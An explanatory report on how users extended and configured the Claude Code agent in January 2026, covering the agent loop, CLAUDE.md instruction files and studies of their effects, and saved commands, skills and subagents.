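# How Claude Code users extended and configured the tool in January 2026

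## Claude Code and its users in January 2026

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. A user starts it in a folder on their own computer and asks for something in ordinary language. Most people do this from a terminal, a window for typing commands, though a desktop app and several other interfaces run the same program. Claude Code then reads files, runs commands and edits code until the model judges the job finished. Its main use is programming, but because it can run any command, it can also sort email or search old documents, and many people used it for such tasks in January 2026.

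Users can change how Claude Code behaves without editing its source code. They write standing instructions, save prompts they use often, connect outside services and set up commands that run automatically. Interest grew quickly after Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and users published many setups over the following weeks. These ranged from a few lines of advice to an arrangement that ran eight copies of Claude Code at once.

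### One request through the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Claude Code is the program that turns some of that text into action, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this program a "harness". Together they make an agent, which is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, Claude Code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

Anthropic traces one request in its guide for developers who build the same loop into their own software. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are small programs that check it. Claude Code sends this to the model along with its own built-in instructions and a list of tools, which are the operations it can perform on the model's behalf. Then the loop begins:

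1. The model responds with a request to use the tool Bash, which runs commands, for the command `npm test`. Claude Code runs the tests on the user's machine and sends back the output: three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. Claude Code reads both and returns the text.
3. The model requests a change to auth.ts and a second run of `npm test`. Claude Code makes the change and runs the tests, and this time all three pass.
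4. The model writes a sentence reporting the fix. Since this response contains no tool request, the loop ends.

The stopping rule in step 4 matters a lot for what users later built, because only the model decides when the work is done. In this example, the tests gave the model good reason to stop, but on a task with no such check, the loop ends just as easily on a result that only looks right.

The user can interrupt at any point or refuse an action when Claude Code asks for approval. The model receives the refusal as the result of its request, and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Until version 2.1.0, in January 2026, a refusal stopped the agent. Anthropic's account of the loop dates from late 2026, but the basic cycle was the same in January.

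A session is one continuous conversation with Claude Code. It belongs to the folder where the user started it, and Claude Code saves the conversation history to disk so the user can resume it later. A new session starts without any of the earlier conversation.

Within a session, the main constraint is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Everything in the window stays there from one pass through the loop to the next, so by the end of the example above it holds the built-in instructions, the tool list, the user's request, two rounds of test output, two files and an edit. A single large file can add thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, which can lose details.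 Users devoted much of the ingenuity in their January setups to working within this limit.

### The surge around New Year 2026

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, but the excitement came later. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found this odd. In *Claude Code Hits Different*, he described a clear jump in performance that seemed to come weeks after the model's release, and guessed that a small product change might have produced large "real (or perceived)" gains. Several users at the time instead credited the holidays, which gave people who had been too busy a free week to try the tool properly. Both explanations could be true, and there is not enough public evidence to tell their effects apart.

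On 27 December, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted a month's tally by Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, who said Claude had written all of his code that month. On 4 January, Willison (2026) called Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an inflection point, saying a small improvement in the models had suddenly made it possible to solve many harder coding problems.

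Between those two posts, on 2 January, Cherny published a thread on X about how he uses the tool. He called his setup "surprisingly vanilla", meaning that Claude Code works well as it comes and that he customises it little. But the thread also described a Slack connection shared by his whole team, a list of commands approved in advance, and several ways to keep Claude working unsupervised for long stretches. His setup was the closest thing users had to an official example, and they treated it as one. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, KothuRoti's submission *The creator of Claude Code's Claude setup* received 568 points.

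Version 2.1.0 followed on 7 January, according to Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.0*. It was a large release, with 1,096 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code 2.1.0 arrives with smoother workflows and smarter agents*. Several of its changes made customising easier. For example, users could now edit a skill without restarting their session.

A few days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, published "Claude Codes", the fullest contemporary collection of what users were doing. Its contents and his other posts place it in the second week of January. In his weekly post *AI #150*, he noted that 2.1.0 had shipped and promised to cover Claude Code "on its own soon". "Claude Codes" treats 2.1.0 as brand new, whereas his third post on the subject, later in January, had already reached version 2.1.14.

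Most of the evidence about the size of the surge concerns attention. The Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, in *Why the Tech World Is Going Crazy for Claude Code* (2026), presented Claude Code as the thing everyone was talking about in January. Montalenti, in *It's official*, counted only 100 mentions in Hacker News stories over six weeks of May and June 2025. By early 2026, when he was writing, single threads about Claude Code were drawing hundreds or thousands of upvotes.

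There is less evidence of actual use. In *AI #151*, Mowshowitz wrote that demand was overwhelming Anthropic's servers. The outage that ended on 14 January is weak evidence of this, because in *Claude Codes #3* he passed on reports that a deployment of new software had caused the worst of it. Better evidence is the analyst Dylan Patel's estimate, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Mowshowitz pointed out that this covers only commits labelled as Claude's, so the true share was higher. The estimate measures the volume of code, not how much of it anyone needed.

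### What users reported

The month's most repeated account of using Claude Code came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. She wrote that people at Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, which coordinate many agents across machines. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". Others soon shortened this to the claim that Claude Code had done a year of a Google team's work in an hour.

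Her own account was more careful. Willison recorded her adding that the result was not perfect, that her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained nothing proprietary, and that she was building "a toy version on top of some of the existing ideas". She also mentioned that at Google "not everyone is aligned", which suggests that part of the year was spent disagreeing about what to build. She had the benefit of that year when she wrote her prompt, and an expert who already knows which ideas survived can specify a system far more briefly than one still finding out.

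So her post is good evidence that Claude Code could produce a credible first version of a difficult system from a short description by someone who knew the field. It is much weaker evidence for the comparison with a year of work. The post also fits Interconnects' observation at the time that the models were far easier to use for building from scratch than for changing a large product already in service.

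Cherny gave more exact figures. He reported that in thirty days he landed 259 pull requests (proposed sets of changes, here accepted into the product). They contained 497 commits, which added 40,000 lines of code and removed 38,000. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 wrote every line. The thirty days began about three days after the model's release.

The figures average between eight and nine pull requests a day, each adding roughly 150 lines and removing almost as many. The code grew by only about 2,000 lines overall, so most of the work was rewriting or replacing existing code, or adding code in one place and deleting it in another. This is normal work on a mature product, and it is some evidence against the view that the model was only good for building new demos.

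The tally shows that one person could keep up this pace for a month without typing code himself. But he built the tool, works for the company that sells it, and was using it on a codebase he knew as well as anyone. He gave no figures for an earlier month, for the hours he spent directing and reviewing, or for how many of the changes later had to be fixed. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of value, since anyone can split the same work into more of them.

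### Mowshowitz's series as a source

"Claude Codes" became a series because the subject outgrew Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, and in *AI #151* he announced that Claude Code news would from then on get its own posts. Each installment groups dozens of posts, mostly from X, under loose headings and adds his comments. Some of the people he quotes are Anthropic staff, some sell tools or advice, and many are simply excited. He was excited too, and told readers of the first installment to "get pretty excited". At the time, he was using Claude Code to build a browser extension that he estimated saved him about ten minutes a day.

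This source is excellent for some purposes. It preserves what people configured, often down to the exact line they typed, at a time when features changed weekly and few users kept records. If a user describes a working hook, somebody had that hook working in January 2026, even if the rest of the account is wrong.

The series is poor evidence of how common any of this was, or how well it usually went. People who tried the tool and were unimpressed had little reason to post. Excerpting also removes qualifications. "Claude Codes", for example, quoted Dogan's opening claim and her remark that the result was imperfect, but left out the toy version and the three paragraphs. Mowshowitz included a section of reasons for caution, and by *Claude Codes #3* he was warning readers against endlessly improving their setups without using them for anything. But other evidence is needed to judge whether the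 effort was worthwhile.

According to Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory*, from late 2026, most users edit only two files, the instruction file and the settings file. The elaborate setups in the January posts were probably unusual in January too.

The posts also go out of date quickly. In January Mowshowitz advised readers to keep their session histories forever by setting the retention period, `cleanupPeriodDays`, to 0. By late 2026 Claude Code rejected that value with an error.

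### Where users could intervene

Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code* explains that each kind of customisation attaches to a particular place in the loop. The kinds differ most in whether the model or Claude Code itself applies them. Instruction files, commands and skills enter the context window as text, which the model usually follows but may not. Claude Code itself applies hooks and permission rules, so they take effect whatever the model does. Users who wanted a guarantee, such as that Claude would never delete a file, therefore tended to use a hook or a permission rule.

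Nearly everything users add or configure exists at two levels, project and personal. Project files sit in the project's folder, mostly in a subfolder named `.claude`, and a team can share them along with the code. Personal files sit in the user's home folder (`~`) and apply to every project. If an ordinary setting differs between the two levels, the project's value overrides the personal one. Instruction files, permission rules and hooks from both levels apply together.

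*Claude Code Settings* (2026), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's settings reference saved on 29 January 2026, also separates project files from personal files, so the layout below applies to both January and late 2026. The table leaves out later additions, such as "mods", which let users add panels and buttons to the interface (Anthropic, *Claude Code Docs*).

| Extension point | What it is | Location (project; personal) | Trigger |
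|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Standing instructions in plain text | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md`; `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | The start of a session |
| Slash command | A saved prompt | `.claude/commands/`; `~/.claude/commands/` | The user types a slash and its name |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, with optional scripts | `.claude/skills/`; `~/.claude/skills/` | The model, when the task calls for it, or the user by name |
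| Subagent | A separate instance of the model with its own context window | `.claude/agents/`; `~/.claude/agents/` | The model hands it a task |
| Hook | A command that runs at a fixed point | `.claude/settings.json`; `~/.claude/settings.json` | An event, such as a file edit |
| Permission rule | A setting that allows, forbids or asks about an action | `.claude/settings.json`; `~/.claude/settings.json` | A tool request that matches the rule |
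| MCP server | A program that offers outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol | `.mcp.json`; `~/.claude.json` | The model requests one of its tools |
| Plugin | An installable bundle of the items above | Listed in `.claude/settings.json`; `~/.claude/settings.json` | The user installs it; each part then has its own trigger |

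## Writing standing instructions in CLAUDE.md

CLAUDE.md is a text file that Claude Code automatically gives to the model at the start of every session. Each session starts without the earlier conversation, so without the file a user would have to explain a project's conventions again every time. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares the file to the briefing a team would give a capable new colleague on their first morning.

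### Where the files lie and when they load

A user can have several instruction files at once. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, lists these locations as of November 2026:

| Level | Location | Whom it affects | When it loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A system folder that administrators control, such as `/etc/claude-code/CLAUDE.md` on Linux | Everyone in the organisation | Start of the session |
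| User | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | One person, in every project | Start of the session |
| Project | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` in the project's folder | Everyone who works on the project | Start of the session |
| Private | `CLAUDE.local.md` in the project's folder | One person, in one project | Start of the session |
| Subfolder | `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder of the project | Everyone who works on that part | When Claude reads or edits a file there |

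Claude Code joins these files end to end, from the broadest to those nearest the folder where the user started the session. No file overrides another, so if a personal file specifies British spelling and the project's file specifies American, the model receives both instructions and may follow either.

The rules in January 2026 were probably much the same. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, Claude Code already loaded the files from every level at launch. The documentation also gave broader files "precedence", but all the files reached the model as text, so this can only have described what the model was supposed to do. Anthropic marked the private file as deprecated, meaning users should stop relying on it, but was recommending it again by April 2026.

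Claude Code sends the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after its built-in instructions. Anthropic calls the text context, not "enforced configuration". Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk after compaction, at least as of late 2026, which gives the file a practical advantage over instructions typed into the conversation.

Everything in the file takes up room in the context window for the whole session, whether or not the task needs it, but most files take up little. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 922 CLAUDE.md files and found a median of 485 words, perhaps 700 tokens, which is well under 1% of a 200,000-token window.

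Splitting long reference material into separate files does not necessarily save space in Claude's context. A line such as `@docs/style.md` imports that document, so Claude Code loads it in full along with the file containing that line. A plain-language instruction to read the document before certain kinds of work does save space, because Claude opens it only when needed. A procedure needed only occasionally can go into a skill. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users could also keep rules in `.claude/rules/` and limit each to certain file types.

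### AGENTS.md

Other coding agents read a file named AGENTS.md for the same purpose. OpenAI's Codex used it first, and more than 60,000 code repositories (project folders with their change history) had adopted it by January 2026, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md by default in January, and in April Anthropic still told users that it "reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md". A team that used several agents could keep its instructions in AGENTS.md and import them into Claude Code by creating a CLAUDE.md with the single line `@AGENTS.md`.

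The default had changed by November. According to Soldani, since version 2.1.277 Claude Code reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the session's folder or any folder above it. Someone who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore stops Claude Code from loading the shared instructions, and gets no warning. A setting makes Claude Code read both files.

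### A short example

Here is an invented file for a small web application, written in Python, that takes bookings for a village hall:

```
# Village hall bookings

- Run tests with `uv run pytest tests/unit`. The full suite takes
  20 minutes, so run it only when asked.
- Store times in UTC. Convert to local time only in `templates/`.
- To cancel a booking, call `Booking.cancel()`. Deleting the record
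  breaks its invoice.
- Never edit a committed file in `migrations/`. Add a new one.
- Before changing prices, read `docs/pricing.md`.
```

The heading only labels the file. The line about tests changes what Claude does after every edit. Without it, Claude would probably find and run all the tests, and the user would wait twenty minutes each time. The line about times settles a choice that a good programmer could make either way, but that has to be consistent across the whole application.

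The cancellation line seems to have been written after somebody deleted a booking and later found an invoice for a booking that no longer existed. Claude could easily make the same mistake if the code gives no hint of the problem. Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database. Editing one that has already run leaves copies of the database with different structures, so a team that could not tolerate a single lapse would add a hook as well as the instruction. The last line adds a few words to each session instead of the whole pricing document, but it works only if Claude opens the document.

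The file doesn't describe the folders or summarize how the application works, because Claude can find out both by looking. Many real files do include these descriptions, and the research has mainly tested whether they should.

### The shared team file

Boris Cherny's thread of 2 January described how Anthropic's own Claude Code team maintains its standing instructions. The team shares one CLAUDE.md, kept in version control. Whenever someone sees Claude make a mistake, they add a line to the file so that Claude will not repeat it. Cherny also tags Claude on colleagues' pull requests and asks it to record a lesson in the file, so the correction goes in along with the code that prompted it. In "Claude Codes", Mowshowitz's version of the habit was to "put that in the claude.md file".

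Users add corrections to the shared file so that Claude follows them in every colleague's next session, not just in one person's current session. Version control also lets the team object to a line, which matters because a bad line affects everyone too.

Anthropic's advice to users, in documentation from April 2026, sets a slightly higher bar. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, when a code review catches something Claude should have known, or when the user keeps typing the same correction. By then Claude Code also had "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself from a user's corrections. These notes stay on one machine, so they do not replace a file the team shares.

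Users who add a line to CLAUDE.md after each mistake Claude makes don't routinely remove old ones. In the repositories that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied, files grew through frequent small additions, and deletions were uncommon. Newer models may no longer make some of the mistakes that old lines guard against, but users won't notice unless they check.

### What people put in their files

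Three studies from 2025 catalogued instruction files in public repositories. Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests*, searched GitHub for CLAUDE.md files created between late February and mid-June of that year. They found 838 and kept 253, from 242 repositories with at least 20 later commits. Two people labelled the topics in each file, and a third helped settle disagreements. Of the 253 files, 77% explained how to build and run the program, 72% covered implementation details such as coding style, 65% described the architecture (how the parts of the program fit together), about 60% covered testing, and only 9% dealt with security.

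Much of the same group then collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories for *Agent READMEs*, adding the equivalent files for Codex and GitHub Copilot. Testing was the most common topic this time, at 76%, but implementation details (71%) and architecture (68%) were again close behind, and security was still rare at 15%. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also rated the files "difficult" to read, using a formula based on word and sentence length. The formula is meant for people reading ordinary prose, so the rating is weak evidence of how well a model handles a list of commands.

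*Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examined 328 files from the 100 most popular suitable repositories that used Claude Code, and sorted their 2,492 section headings into topics. Headings about architecture appeared in 73% of files, general development guidelines in 45%, testing in 35% and commands in 33%. The figures for testing and commands are lower at least partly because of the method, since a test command under the heading "Development" would not count as testing.

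These samples leave out private company repositories and personal files, but in each one most authors describe the architecture. The next question is whether these descriptions help Claude.

### Effects on success and cost

The largest direct test is *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai. They gave coding agents real tasks from open-source projects, with and without an instruction file, and used tests to check whether the agents' code worked. One set had 300 tasks from popular Python repositories that had no such files. The researchers built the other set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written their own. They ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two models, and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent attempted the 138 tasks with no file, with a file it had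 generated using the recommended command (`/init` in Claude Code), and with the developers' file.

People sometimes cite this work as showing that instruction files lower task success, as McMillan (2026) does in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. The cited paper's current text makes a weaker claim, that the files have no significant effect. Generated files lowered success by half a point on the popular repositories and by two points on the others, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones.

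Claude Code was the only agent that did worse with the developers' files than with no file. It solved 101 of the 138 tasks (73.2%) with no file, 97 (70.3%) with the developers' file and 90 (65.2%) with a file it generated itself. The drop of four tasks with the developers' file means very little, particularly as each agent tried each task only once. The drop of eleven with its own file was the largest for any agent in the evaluation, and is a decent reason to read the output of `/init` before committing it.

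The evidence on cost is firmer. Generated files raised cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%. With developer-written files, Claude Code's average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30, or 13%.

Very little of this extra cost comes from the file's length. Gloaguen and colleagues found no link between length and the cost of a task. They found that agents followed the instructions, which took more work. With a file present, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more. When the researchers cut the section on testing from the generated files and reran Codex on the 138 tasks, cost fell by about a fifth, with no significant change in success. Extra testing may still be worth paying for in a real project, where the agent's change has to work with everyone else's code.

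They also tested the overviews directly, by counting how many steps an agent took before it first opened a file that the real fix had changed. Overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number, probably because they repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated files improved success by 2.7 points on average. (They left Claude Code out of this part because of its cost.) An overview might therefore help agents in a project with no documentation, and it would help human readers too.

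Two smaller studies fit this picture only partly. Lulla and colleagues ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell by 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17%. This seems to contradict the ETH result, but the researchers had selected files that covered both architecture and conventions. They also did not test whether the code worked, so a faster wrong answer would have counted as an improvement. They did look over 50 of the outputs and judged them to be genuine attempts.

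*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and checked the code with hidden tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its runs with no instructions and 56% with the project's AGENTS.md in its context. Codex passed 59% without the file and 57% with it. With 15 to 17 tasks from three repositories, the study would have missed a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so its results are weak evidence. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. The agents had written subtly wrong code or chosen the wrong design, and facts about the repository would not have prevented these errors.

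### How reliably Claude follows the file

A file can only help if the model does what is in it. McMillan tested this in May 2026 with a deliberately trivial instruction, that every function Claude wrote or changed must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two codebases, he varied four things:

- the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the instruction, from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom
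- the number of files, from one to four
- whether another file contained an instruction that contradicted it

File length, position, number of files and contradiction made no detectable difference to compliance. Compliance was 60% with the 25-line file and 64% with the 500-line one, and it was 64% both with and without the contradiction. The evidence that length and contradiction have little effect is fairly strong within the range he tested, but he could not rule out effects smaller than about six points for position and number of files.

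Without a CLAUDE.md file, Claude never wrote the comment, so the instruction had an effect. But Claude didn't follow it on roughly a third of functions, even though it was about as easy to follow as an instruction can be. The task affected compliance far more than the file's layout did. Compliance ranged from 84% when Claude built a single button to 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, which would reduce a 70% rate to about 57% over ten functions. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it. One of his three longer tasks showed no overall decline. He also ran Claude Code on single requests without replies, so the result may not apply to a long conversation in which the user corrects it.

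For a convention that has to hold everywhere, then, a line in CLAUDE.md is a start, and an automatic check should catch the rest.

### The case for short, corrected files

In its course material, Anthropic tells teams to generate a CLAUDE.md file with its `/init` command and then cut it down to what a new colleague would need on the first day: the build and test commands, the conventions that matter, and the things Claude keeps getting wrong. *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* (Kyle, 2025) starts from the point that CLAUDE.md is the only file that goes into every conversation by default. McMillan cites Kyle's guide for a limit of about 300 lines, and Soldani recommends fewer than 200.

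The numerical limits have little support. McMillan found no effect of length up to 500 lines, and Gloaguen and colleagues found none on success or cost. But McMillan tracked only one instruction while the rest of the file grew, so his results don't show whether Claude can follow fifty demanding rules as well as it follows five.

The argument about content is stronger. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a tool for running Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. One line can therefore switch an agent to the tool a project uses. When the file in one of Khatri's repositories included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That comparison rests on five tasks and could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible.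 The village hall example is meant to achieve the same kind of saving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from the ETH work that narrow rules that prevent a known failure may be worth the overhead even if typical files are not.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write only what an agent needs and cannot find in the project's existing documentation, which is close to what Anthropic tells teams to keep. The evidence counts mainly against long descriptions of the codebase, which most people include.

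The results apply to a file like the one Cherny's team keeps only to the extent that the tested files resemble it. The 12 developer-written files resemble typical hand-maintained files, but perhaps not the best ones. Projects were using them, and they averaged 641 words, which is not unusually long. Software for detecting AI-written text rated them much less likely to be machine-written than the generated files. But 8 of the 12 had a dedicated overview of the codebase, and nobody recorded how many lines in the 12 files came from correcting an agent's mistakes.

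The scoring is a bigger problem. The ETH tests checked whether a bug was gone or a feature worked, but many corrections concern other things, such as a preferred style or a function that colleagues have agreed not to use. Code that ignored these corrections could pass every test and still annoy the reviewer. A file that prevented this would have earned no credit for it in the evaluation, and its extra tokens would have counted against it.

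A study could settle the question for a corrected file by repeating the tasks that led to a team's recorded mistakes, with and without the relevant line, and counting how often each mistake returns. None of these studies did this, but a team could do it for around $50, which covers forty runs at the ETH figure of about $1.30 per Claude Code run. Forty runs are far too few to detect a two-point change in overall success, but they are enough to show whether a line works if its effect is roughly as large as the one McMillan measured, where the behaviour went from never occurring to occurring about two times in three.

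## Saving workflows as commands, skills and subagents

CLAUDE.md takes up context in every session, so it is a poor place for a procedure that a user needs only once a week, such as publishing a new version. In January 2026, Claude Code users could instead save such a procedure as a slash command, a skill or a subagent. All three are mainly text files that a user can write in a few minutes or have Claude write. They differ in how much text reaches the model, when it arrives and who triggers it.

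| | What enters the main session's context | When | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slash command | The saved prompt | When someone calls it | Usually the user, by typing its name |
| Skill | A short description, then the full instructions | The description at the start, the instructions on use | Claude, or the user by typing its name |
| Subagent | A short description, then the subagent's final report | The description at the start, the report when the subagent finishes | Claude, on its own or because the user asks |

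### A command that gathers its own facts

A slash command is the simplest of these. The user saves a prompt as a file in `.claude/commands/`, and the file's name becomes the command, so `review.md` runs when the user types `/review`. Claude Code sends the prompt as if the user had typed it. Any text after the command name, such as a bug report number, fills a placeholder in the prompt.

Boris Cherny has a command for every routine he repeats many times a day, according to *How the Creator of Claude Code Actually Uses Claude Code*, a newsletter account of his setup. He uses `/commit-push-pr` daily to have Claude save the current changes as a commit, upload them and open a pull request. His team keeps its commands in version control with the code, so everyone has the same ones.

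`/commit-push-pr` includes a useful line that runs `git status`, the command that lists which files have changed. Claude Code runs it first and puts the output into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to request it and wait for the result. This saves one pass through the loop, probably a few seconds, but Cherny was landing eight or nine pull requests a day. The model also can't skip the check, because the result is already in the prompt.

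Claude could also call these commands, so even at the start of January it was only roughly true that users triggered commands and Claude triggered skills.

### How a skill loads

Claude Code has supported skills since 16 October 2025. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a guide from late 2026, recommends writing a skill when a user keeps pasting the same instructions, or when part of CLAUDE.md "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact".

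In the village hall example, a skill could replace the line about the pricing document. This invented one would go in `.claude/skills/change-prices/SKILL.md`, with the pricing document beside it as `rules.md`:

```
---
name: change-prices
description: Changes hire prices for the village hall. Use when the
  user asks to raise, lower or add a price or a discount.
---

Prices now in force:

!`uv run python scripts/show_prices.py`

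1. Read [rules.md](rules.md) before editing anything.
2. Add the new price with a start date. Keep the old one, because
   existing invoices refer to it.
3. Run `uv run pytest tests/unit/test_prices.py`.
4. Show the user the old and new prices side by side.
```

The part between the dashed lines, the frontmatter, holds settings. The rest is the instructions. One run goes like this:

1. The user starts a session. Claude Code reads the frontmatter of every skill and gives the model the names and descriptions. For this skill that is about 30 tokens, and the model sees nothing else of it.
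2. The user types "The committee wants £18 an hour from April". The request doesn't name the skill, but it fits the description, so the model asks Claude Code to load `change-prices`. Until 23 January Claude Code asked the user to approve this step. After that it asked only if the skill brought extra permissions or hooks with it.
3. Claude Code opens the file, runs `show_prices.py` and replaces that line with the script's output. It adds the result to the conversation as one message. The model therefore sees the current prices, and never sees the command that produced them.
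4. The model follows the first instruction and reads `rules.md`, which only now takes up any room in the context window.
5. The model adds the price, runs the tests and shows the comparison.

This arrangement saves a lot of room in the context window once there are many skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 767,000 public skills and found that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long. Putting twenty files of that length in CLAUDE.md would use 24,000 tokens in every session, or 12% of a 200,000-token window, while twenty descriptions use perhaps 1,000. A skill can also include scripts, which Claude runs without reading, so only their output enters the window.

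Step 2 is the weak point because the model chooses from the descriptions alone, so a vague description can leave a good skill unused. Claude Code also limits the total length of the descriptions and shortens them when there are enough skills to exceed the limit, which Anthropic changed to 2% of the context window on 5 February. The user can always get around both problems by typing the skill's name.

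The frontmatter setting `disable-model-invocation` lets only the user run a skill and removes the skill's description from the model's context. Anthropic suggests it for skills that deploy software: "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." If Claude tries to run the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call. The opposite setting, `user-invocable: false`, hides a skill from the user's menu and suits background knowledge, such as how an old system works.

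A loaded skill stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and Claude Code does not reread the file on later turns. As of late 2026, Claude Code restores only the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill after compaction, up to 25,000 tokens in total, so a long skill can lose its ending partway through a long job.

### Subagents and the code-simplifier

To hand a task to a subagent, the model in the main session writes an assignment. Claude Code starts the subagent with that assignment and the subagent's saved instructions. The subagent then runs its own loop until it finishes, and returns only its final report to the main session.

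Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which Anthropic added in October 2025, shows why this is useful. It searches a codebase using Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model. If Explore reads thirty files to find where the program calculates discounts, those files take up space in its own context window, and the main session receives only a paragraph naming the right file. The drawback is that a subagent starts without the earlier conversation. If the user explained an hour ago that one folder is obsolete, the subagent has that information only if the assignment includes it.

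Users define their own subagents in `.claude/agents/`, with frontmatter and instructions much like a skill's. The frontmatter can limit which tools a subagent can use. For example, a reviewer without tools for editing files or running commands that could change them can only report what it finds. Since November 2025, the frontmatter can also list skills, which load in full when the subagent starts.

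Cherny regularly used a subagent called code-simplifier, which simplifies the code after Claude has finished. His team released it to the public in January. In the comments on "Claude Codes" at LessWrong, one programmer made a common complaint, that Claude could usually implement a feature as correctly and efficiently as they would have, but almost never as simply. They typically rewrote the result at half the length, and they hoped code-simplifier would do this for them.

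Another commenter, who tried it a couple of times, said it merged single-use functions and variables into the surrounding code, tidied if-else blocks, and was "very eager" to delete Claude's own wordy comments. It did not attempt higher-level changes, such as reorganising which part of the program does what. The commenter thought it mildly useful, but expected a small, fast model to do the same job in a tenth of the time.

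That is one person's brief trial, but the result is plausible. A fresh subagent can tell from the code alone that a variable is unnecessary. To tell that a whole layer is unnecessary, it would have to know what the program is for and how it is meant to develop, and much of that is in the conversation, which it doesn't get.

### What version 2.1.0 changed

Several of the changes in version 2.1.0, released on 7 January, concerned skills. According to the changelog that Anthropic (2026) publishes, Claude Code now reloaded new and edited skills without a restart. The line `context: fork` in a skill's frontmatter made the skill run in a separate context, as a subagent. An `agent` line named which kind of subagent should run it. And skills now appeared by default in the menu that opens when the user types a slash, as VentureBeat noted at the time, so users could call a skill in the same way as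 a command. (The release also let users attach hooks to a skill.)

Immediate reloading mattered because Claude can write skills, which are text files, sometimes with a script. Before 2.1.0, a user who asked Claude for a new skill had to restart before trying it, which interrupted the work that had prompted the request. From 7 January, Claude could write a skill and use it in the same session. Once Claude writes the file, Claude Code detects it and adds its description to the model's context, so Claude can load the skill for the next request. If the skill is faulty, Claude can correct it and try again.

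Mowshowitz half-jokingly put this under the heading of recursive self-improvement. Claude accumulates written procedures and working scripts that it can use in later sessions, while the model and its permissions stay the same.

His example came from Riley Brown, who asked Claude to connect itself to Nano Banana, Google's image model, since Claude Code has no image generator of its own. Claude wrote a skill for this, so Brown did not have to program the connection, and he then shared the skill for others to copy. Such a skill probably needs little more than a script that sends a description to Google's service and saves the picture, plus a few lines on when to use it.

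Skills can also call each other. When a user asked whether Claude Code could chain them, Cherny answered that the user only had to ask Claude in ordinary language to use them in order, or to give them to subagents working in parallel. The user could then save that request as another skill.

Siqi Chen's `/claude-continuous-learning` is meant to have Claude save what it learns while working, without waiting for the user to ask. Mowshowitz had Claude assess it and reported in *Claude Codes #3* that Claude thought it could be good for codebases where there is always something new to learn, but that "the overhead and risk of clutter are real".

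Clutter is a problem because every skill that Claude saves adds a description to every later session and gives the model one more option to choose wrongly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that in the clearest experiment on this, agents got worse at picking the right skill when a plain list held between 64 and 128 skills. Somebody who saves two skills a day would reach 64 in about a month.

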